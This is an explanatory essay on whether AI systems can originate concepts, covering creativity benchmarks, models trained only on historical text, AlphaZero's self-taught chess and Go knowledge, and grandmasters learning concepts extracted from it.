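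Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, but not what kind of step each solution required. Yiyou Sun and colleagues designed the OMEGA benchmark (2025) to test three kinds separately, inspired by Boden's three types of creativity. Programs generate both the training and test problems, so the difference between them is known exactly. Exploratory tests use the same skill on harder cases, such as counting rectangles among the corners of a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Compositional tests require combining two skills that the model practised separately. Transformative tests resemble the training problems, but the familiar method fails or takes far too long. Similarly, a child who had learned to add numbers one at a time would need a new method to add up all the numbers from one to a million.

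Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with reinforcement learning. The models improved a lot on the exploratory tests, only modestly on the compositional ones, and little or not at all on the transformative ones.

OMEGA's weak compositional result is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' findings. OMEGA's models practised their skills in isolation, and Yuan's model also failed to combine functions when it had practised only single ones. Models of this size seem to learn to combine skills when their training rewards combining them. It is less clear whether they would learn to change method in a similar way, because OMEGA's training problems did not reward doing so. Even a perfect score on the transformative tests would be modest evidence of new concepts, since people wrote the tests with a better method already in mind.

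In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Varshney and others trained small language models to connect ideas in an artificial network under stated constraints. They scored each answer for novelty and for utility, meaning how well it met the constraints. More novel answers tended to be less useful, and this trade-off persisted as the models grew. They think it may explain why experts can find language models' research ideas original but hard to carry out.

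Any method that generates combinations should show some trade-off of this kind, because most unusual combinations are bad. The trade-off would count against language models in particular only if people faced a milder one, which the experiment could not test because it had no human participants. The models were also thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so their scaling trend is a weak basis for predicting what much larger models will do.

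### Orbits without gravity

The experiments described so far judged models by their answers. In the 2025 study that Zahavy cites, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues asked whether a model that gives correct answers has found the concept behind them. They simulated many planetary systems obeying Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were very accurate.

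Newton explained such orbits with a force between every two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the outputs. If the network had organized its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for its outputs to follow that law. Instead, the formulas were full of nested sines and cosines. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the network had a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

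A network doesn't need a law of gravity to predict orbits well. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse. Once several positions are known, geometry gives the rest of the ellipse, and Kepler's rules give the planet's speed at each point. Kepler could predict the positions of planets decades before Newton. Newton's concept added that the same law also covers falling apples and the tides. The network's training included no such cases, so nothing in it favoured a universal force over an accurate method of continuing curves.

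This makes the study good evidence that a network can predict accurately without forming a general concept, but weaker evidence that networks cannot form one. A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), supports that reading. Ziming Liu and colleagues changed how a transformer handles positions and trained it on noisy data, and it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and quantities corresponding to Newton's force appeared inside the network. So a network of this general kind can arrive at the concept, but Liu and colleagues had supplied an important part of it, the assumption that a planet's next move depends only on its present state.

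### Models whose knowledge stops at a date

The best-known proposal for testing whether AI can originate a theory also involves gravity. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would need a historical-cutoff model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date.

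By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model trained on these papers would start with what Zahavy considers the decisive leap, and much of the remaining work was deduction. A proper test of his argument would need a training cutoff before 1907.

A more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, appeared in May 2026. Developers first submit the design of their system and its training procedure. A committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it, so nobody can build a system around one discovery. The testers describe the unsolved problem without pointing to the facts that turned out to be crucial. The system may ask for experiments, and experts provide the results if people at the time could have carried them out. It passes if its solution is formally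 equivalent to the historical one or better. The proposal does not specify how long a system may take or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

The most direct attempt so far is much less strict. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.29-billion-parameter model called GPT-1900 in a project named Machina Mirabilis. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one version trained first on general text from before 1900, then on five passes over physics texts from the same period, then on example conversations, and then in a stage Hla calls discovery RL. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, including accounts of Max Planck's early work but nothing on special relativity.

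Hla described physical observations to the model and asked it to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, he included the thought experiment about an elevator. He reports that the model mostly failed, and often imitated the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Its best answer was on the photoelectric effect, where it proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

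This does resemble Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate packets, now called photons. But Einstein also said how much energy each packet carries, and this is what makes the idea useful. If the frequency of the light is ν and an electron uses up energy W in escaping from the metal, it leaves with at most

E = h × ν − W

where h is Planck's constant. It follows that brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them any faster, whereas light of a higher frequency does. "Independent pulses" implies nothing about frequency. The general idea was not new in 1900 either, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier and his books were widely available. The answer therefore does poorly on at least the first two of the four tests: something like it was already in the record, and it did no work that existing concepts did not do.

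The largest historical-cutoff model with a published report is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it. Instead, they tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt, with 100 attempts at each problem. Talkie did far worse than an otherwise identical model trained on web text, though historical-cutoff models slowly improve with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing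 a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That seems reasonable, but any arithmetic book from 1930 contains the idea that subtraction undoes addition. The model applied an old concept in a notation that was not in its training data.

### Leaks from the future

Old documents are hard to date. Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, yet the model could name the president of the United States in 1936 and list the laws he had signed. It could also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later facts may have entered the text because a modern editor added an introduction to an old book, or because a library catalogue gave the wrong year. The software that turns scanned pages into text may also have added them. Levine and colleagues found that modern programs of this kind, which contain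 language models, sometimes insert modern facts.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced some leaks to their source. They trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1913. Some of its answers nevertheless drew on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue often dated a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to the Victorian era. This error is especially serious for a test about physics, because several physics journals that began in the nineteenth century later published articles on general relativity.

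One way to look for leaks is to measure how improbable descriptions of later events are under a model. If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^(−120), the description's surprise is 120/100 = 1.2 bits per byte. For Talkie, the surprise of historical events rises after 1930. Luo and colleagues found similar rises around the cutoffs of other models, while surprise stayed flat for a modern model.

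This is weaker evidence than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese up to 1840, whose surprise rises gradually, starting before the cutoff. A more serious problem is that surprise also rises for models without that cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test text itself. The early rise is partly because people write history late. The official chronicles of the reign that began in 1820 were compiled only in 1856, so a model with an 1840 cutoff has few accounts of the twenty years before it. A model with a 1911 cutoff would probably have a similar gap, with plenty about Newton and relatively little about the physics of the previous decade.

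Luo and colleagues also asked the models about events from before and after their cutoffs. Under the strict criterion, which required the right year and correct details, no model scored above 0.1% on later events. But the models recalled few of the earlier events too. A model can fail to produce an idea from its training text when asked one question, so a low score does not prove that the text contained nothing about later events.

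Later training can also introduce modern ideas into a model first trained on old text. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this made it less true to its period. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by restricting answers to words from the historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

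### Small corpora and helpful prompts

Cleaner datasets are usually smaller, and models trained on them are less capable. The table gives results from Luo and colleagues. The recall column is for versions trained to hold conversations, and the other two columns are for base models. Both science tests are multiple-choice tests for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
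|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | modern | 4 billion | not tested | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar vocabulary. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM improved and the modern models got worse. But a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, so Hla's mostly negative result is weak evidence about language models in general.

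*TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on text up to 1875, when asked about the word "computer", ended up describing an enlarged lung. In its training text, computation mostly appeared in life-insurance tables and medical statistics, so "computer" led to calculation, then to death rates, then to disease. *TimeCapsule* treats the answer as a reasonable inference from that text. It may be, but it also fits a system that can only place new things in its old categories.

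More historical text would help, up to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Text quality also matters. With the same amount of computing, models trained on standard machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Language is a further problem, because TypewriterLM's corpus is entirely English and Einstein and Planck published mainly in German. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of the corpus.

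Experimenters are also tempted to help a weak model. Hla's elevator prompt described the situation from which Einstein drew the equivalence principle, so the model only had to draw the conclusion. Even a neutral prompt about the photoelectric effect is a hint. Physics had many unexplained observations in 1900, most of which did not lead to a new theory of light, and the experimenter chose this one knowing that it did.

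Hindsight can affect the result again when someone reads the answers. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something that sounds like Einstein, the formula for pass@k gives a researcher who collects a thousand answers a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. In the experiments on reinforcement learning, a program could recognize a correct answer because the solution was known. A physicist in 1905 had no such program and would have had to pick the one good idea from among 999 bad ones. A fair test should therefore make the system choose which answer to submit. The Einstein Test does this by scoring the solution that the system asserts.

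### What a pass or a failure would mean

If a model passed the test without leaks or hints, it would be hard to maintain that language models cannot form new explanatory concepts. The concept would be absent from the model's training data, and physicists have shown over the past century that general relativity is useful, general and teachable. A sceptic could still call the model's result a recombination of Riemann's geometry with Newton's and Maxwell's physics, but would then have to describe Einstein's work the same way.

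The test cannot show whether a model can form concepts that no person would have thought of, because a model passes by matching something a person did think of. A model that proposed a strange but workable alternative to general relativity would probably fail unless the judges recognized it as better, even though such a theory would be more relevant to the question of unanticipated concepts than a copy of Einstein's.

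A failure would be harder to interpret. Almost every physicist in 1911 had access to the same literature and did not find general relativity, but that doesn't mean they were incapable of abduction. Likewise, a single failed run by a strong model would not show that the model is incapable of it. Repeated failures on many breakthroughs, including modest ones that several people reached independently, would be stronger evidence.

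Artificial worlds avoid some of these problems. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests inventing universes with hidden laws and testing whether AI systems can find simple theories of them. No earlier publication can contain the answers, and designers can create as many universes as they like. The paper also points out that a system might succeed in these worlds and in historical tests without producing a comparable advance in real physics, because the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or too hard to test.

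*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses the idea of altered physics and scores four steps separately: finding a regularity, stating it so that someone else can apply it, predicting from it, and reviewing the result. Researchers could then distinguish a model that never noticed the regularity from one that noticed it but could not state it in a usable form, which they could not do from a single verdict on whether the model discovered relativity.

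## Strategies that Go and chess programs found by self-play

Board games have the same advantage as invented universes. The rules are complete, and a program can generate all its experience by playing, so researchers don't have to date old texts or worry about later ones leaking in. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games.

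### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's central part is a neural network. Given a position s, it outputs a probability p for every move and a single number v:

(p, v) = f(s)

The number v is the network's forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's internal numbers are random at the start of training, so its first suggestions and forecasts are useless.

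AlphaZero improves on them by searching. Before each move it tries out hundreds of continuations, one at a time, each time following the moves with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives this formula for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Q is the average forecast for the positions the move has led to, and is 0 until the first try. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable, later tries moves it has explored less, and continues with those if their forecasts are good.

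Suppose c is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.05. The search tries A 25 times, with an average forecast of 0.13. A now scores 0.13 + 0.6 × 5/26, or about 0.245, while the untried B scores 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the search tries B. If the forecast there is 0.3, B's score rises to about 0.43 and the search keeps returning to it. By the end, B might have received 1,200 of 1,600 tries, giving it a recommended probability of 0.75.

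The network then learns from the search. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

where z is the actual result, π is the share of tries each move received, and the sum runs over all moves. (There is also a small penalty on large internal numbers.) The squared term shrinks as the forecasts approach the results. The rest shrinks as the network's probabilities approach the search's, so B's probability would rise from 0.05 towards 0.75. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

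AlphaZero uses no human games, so it cannot be recombining human play. People did supply the rules and the goal of winning, and they designed the network to suit a grid. They also built AlphaGo Zero, but not AlphaZero, to use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to play. Calling AlphaZero's games recombinations of legal moves is uninformative because that is true of every game, just as every sentence is a recombination of letters.

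### Move 37 and the corner sequences

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Commentators first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, according to Google DeepMind (2026). A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move.

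AlphaGo could make that estimate because, unlike its successors, it began from human games. Google DeepMind first trained it on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. The move was a shoulder hit, a known type of move in which a player puts a stone diagonally above an opposing one. It surprised people because of its distance from the edge, which by conventional teaching gives the opponent too much territory. A sceptic can therefore describe it as a familiar move played in an unusual place, but imitation would hardly ever have produced it. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh the low probability that a human would play it.

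AlphaGo Zero is better evidence because it started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

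Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero arrived at several of these by itself. After 47 hours of training, it most often played a corner invasion that professionals also use. Later it came to prefer a previously unknown variation. The new sequence was useful, but a single sequence is closer to a good solution than to a concept. The concept, if there is one, would be whatever in the network made it rate the new sequence above the old one.

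AlphaZero's chess results suggest that its network contains much of this kind of judgement. Over 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program whose evaluation rules people had written and tuned, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it had to dismiss most moves without looking at their consequences. It also found the 12 most common human openings independently. Chess players noticed how readily it gave up pawns or pieces for lasting pressure rather than immediate gain. Human masters had made such sacrifices since the nineteenth century, though less readily.

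### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They expressed each concept as a function that gives every position a number, such as 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of these functions from Stockfish and wrote 116 more. Then they tried to predict each number from a weighted sum of the network's activations, at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. For concepts on a continuous scale, they measured the fit by r², which is 0 when the prediction is no better than always guessing the average.

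Many concepts became predictable in a recognizable order. Material, the value of the pieces each side has left, began to influence the network's forecasts at around 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Standard openings became established between 25,000 and 60,000. By 64,000 steps, the activations predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between successive versions before seeing any of these measurements. He too thought the program had first learned the value of material and then become better at judging attacks on the king.

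So AlphaZero had formed concepts that nobody gave it. Chess players already had these concepts, which means they were anticipated, and in this respect AlphaZero resembles Boden's twelve-year-old. But the result is evidence that a machine can form a concept without getting it from people or human data.

The study is much less informative about concepts that people lack, because it searched only for human ones. An imperfect fit might indicate an unfamiliar concept, but it could also have another cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish plays out such exchanges in its search, so its scoring function can ignore them, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. The probes also show only correlation, so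 the network might be using something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. A later study looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not have.

The program's opening history differed from the human one. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is how often players choose each move. H ranges from 0, when everyone plays the same move, to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, when all 20 legal first moves are equally common. In recorded games from before 1800, H was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits. AlphaZero's H fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs.

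Different starting points help explain this contrast. A network that begins by rating all moves equally can only become more selective, while early human players already favoured certain moves. A more interesting example is the Berlin defence, one of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening. Players long thought the Berlin slightly inferior to moving a pawn on the edge of the board, until Kramnik's success with it helped change their minds. Two of four AlphaZero runs chose the Berlin about 90% of the time, and the other two preferred the pawn move almost as strongly. The two replies are about equally good, so their strength does not determine which one a learner will prefer.

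### What professional Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It graded the moves with KataGo, a program that learned mainly by self-play. A move's quality is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gave up compared with KataGo's best move. A move with a 52% chance of winning scores 97 if the best move had a 55% chance. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

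Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence of moves that no earlier recorded game contained. After 2016, players reached such moves earlier in the game. The quality of ordinary moves rose by 0.60 points and that of novel moves by 1.11. Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

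Memorization does not explain all of this. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players seem to have learned something they could apply to new positions, which is what the fourth test requires. But the study doesn't identify what they learned and cannot prove that AI caused the change. The grading is also slightly circular, because players who train with programs like KataGo will score better simply by favoring the same kinds of moves. Most of those moves are probably good, since such programs easily beat professionals.

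By another measure, AlphaGo may have accelerated a change in professional play that was already under way. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly the groups of stones and disputed areas on the board depend on one another. Where this "tension" is high, one move can affect many areas at once. In professional games, tension was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. General improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because tension falls with skill among amateurs. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs played only at strong amateur level, so it is not obvious what professionals would have learned from them.

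### Positions the programs misjudge

A Go player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

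One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable. The method also works against other strong Go programs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its practice games to start from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, but after further training the attacking program won 47% of its games against a repaired version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) retested this repair after more training and tested two others. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won, including when the defending program ran 65,536 search steps per move.

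| Repair | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of new attacks and new defences | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people find all of them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns to judge a group's safety piece by piece, a method that fails for large rings. The transformer's failure makes the type of network a less likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the opponent has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

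A ladder is a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled them.

Professionals may have similar undiscovered weaknesses, since nobody can train an attacker on millions of games against one unchanging person. But the ring positions show that a program can far surpass human players without having all their concepts. Its idea of a safe group works in nearly every training game but fails on a shape that an amateur can assess by counting empty points. Similarly, Vafa's network predicted orbits accurately without learning a general law of gravity.

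### Exploring or transforming?

In Boden's terms, the programs' discoveries are exploratory, since the rules of the games stayed the same and every move the programs played was already legal. They count as transformational only if the conventions of human play are treated as the rules. Move 37 went against those conventions, and professionals have since departed from precedent earlier and with less harm to their play. But AlphaGo Zero was never trained on the conventions, so any transformation took place among human players. Even for them, the change was milder than the shift to non-Euclidean geometry, because Euclid's axioms rule out non-Euclidean triangles, whereas Go teachers only advised against moves like move 37.

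Kramnik, rather than AlphaZero, proposed several changes to the rules of chess, and researchers used AlphaZero to find out how each variant would play.

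## Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero mainly for concepts that chess players already had. They also grouped its activations without labels, but the groups they could explain matched familiar ideas too. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first version 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including several of McGrath's co-authors, looked for concepts that players did not have. They started from positions in which AlphaZero preferred one plan to another, rather than from a list of concepts, and looked for what distinguished the two plans inside the network.

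The researchers were looking for what they call superhuman knowledge. The term covers both knowledge people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have. The second kind could be a recombination of human concepts, so finding superhuman knowledge in AlphaZero would not settle whether it does more than recombine them.

### A vector for each plan

Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero's search settles on a plan for a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a concept vector in the network. If a line of play gives White more active pieces, for example, the activations along it should lie further in the "active pieces" direction than the activations along a line that AlphaZero rejected. They looked for the simplest vector with this property:

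minimize ‖v‖₁

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and j ≤ J

Here v is the unknown concept vector, with one entry for each activation in a chosen layer of the network. The list z⁺(t) contains the activations for the position t moves into the chosen line. The list z⁻(t, j) contains those for the position at the same depth in a rejected line that leaves the chosen line at step j. T is the length of the chosen line, and J is T − 5, so that even the last rejected line has time to develop. The product v · z multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which fits Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss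 of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality.

The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only better than nearby ones. But a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality as written, so the inequalities need a minimum gap between their two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has only three activations. The activations for the chosen line exceed those for the rejected line by (2, 1, −1) at the first step and by (2, −3, 1) at the second. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), because only the first activation is higher at both steps.

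This procedure produces a vector for almost any pair of plans, whether or not they reflect a concept. A line of ten positions with five rejected alternatives gives at most 50 inequalities, while each layer that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. They acknowledge that many of the vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position.

To improve their odds, the researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's games where the program disagreed with a version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker. (Elo is the standard chess rating, and a player with a 75-point advantage scores about 61% against the weaker player.) The disagreements probably reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

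To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, AlphaZero's games covered 6,771 and the human games 6,544. They take the surplus as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. The raw positions covered 728 directions in AlphaZero's games and 730 in the human games, so variety on the board does not explain the surplus. But the network had trained only on AlphaZero's games, so it may simply distinguish more finely among positions like those.

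### Testing for teachability and novelty

The first filter removed concepts that could not be taught to another network. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. As a student they took an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to reduce

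Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a move, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all moves. Then they counted how often teacher and student chose the same move in prototypes that the student had not seen.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the concept as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less. However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably better chess in general rather than the particular concept.

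The second filter tested novelty. From the activations for human games, Schut and colleagues computed a set of standard directions, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and from those for AlphaZero's games another set, u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They then measured how well k directions from each set could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The numbers βᵢ and γᵢ are the amounts of each direction used, and each term is the smallest squared error they can leave. Suppose v is (3, 4), the human games supply the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 3, which leaves a squared error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's direction can reproduce the 4, which leaves 3² = 9. The novelty is therefore 16 − 9 = 7. A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every value of k tested.

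The teachability step, which includes the rule for choosing a student, removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty test is the weaker of the two. Schut and colleagues extracted the vectors from AlphaZero's own games, so one would expect directions from those games to reconstruct them better than directions from human games. They also compared AlphaZero with only one sample of human games. Players may know an idea from books or analysis but rarely get to use it, and the network might represent an idea differently if it was common in positions unlike AlphaZero's. Passing the test is evidence that a concept is unusual in human play, but it falls well short of showing that the concept is absent from the human record.

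### A bishop that takes two moves to reach its square

In one of the published puzzles, the grandmaster had to choose White's ninth move and put a bishop on the square e3. This is a natural choice because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. If Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

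AlphaZero has in effect given Black a free move, but that move weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this trade, even though players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop as six together. If Black's pawn were still on h7 instead of h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and, five moves later, offers a pawn near White's own king. In both puzzles, a modest move places a piece better and prepares an unconventional sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they concede that what the puzzles share is not obvious and that their description may be incomplete. They also fitted a graph relating the concept's vector to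 known concepts, which linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

A second concept involves switching sides of the board. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

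Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew how to provoke a pawn weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. They locate the novelty in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and in the positions where it applies them. By that description, the concept is a recombination. It could still be a concept if players can learn something from one puzzle and use it in the next.

### Four grandmasters

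To find out, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The player solved puzzles without help, which gave a baseline.
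2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
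|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be correct if that player had scored 7 out of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. On the concept that includes the bishop puzzle, the player went from zero to two correct answers out of four.

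The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One player described the positions as "very complicated". After seeing AlphaZero's solution, a player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### Concept, calculation or practice

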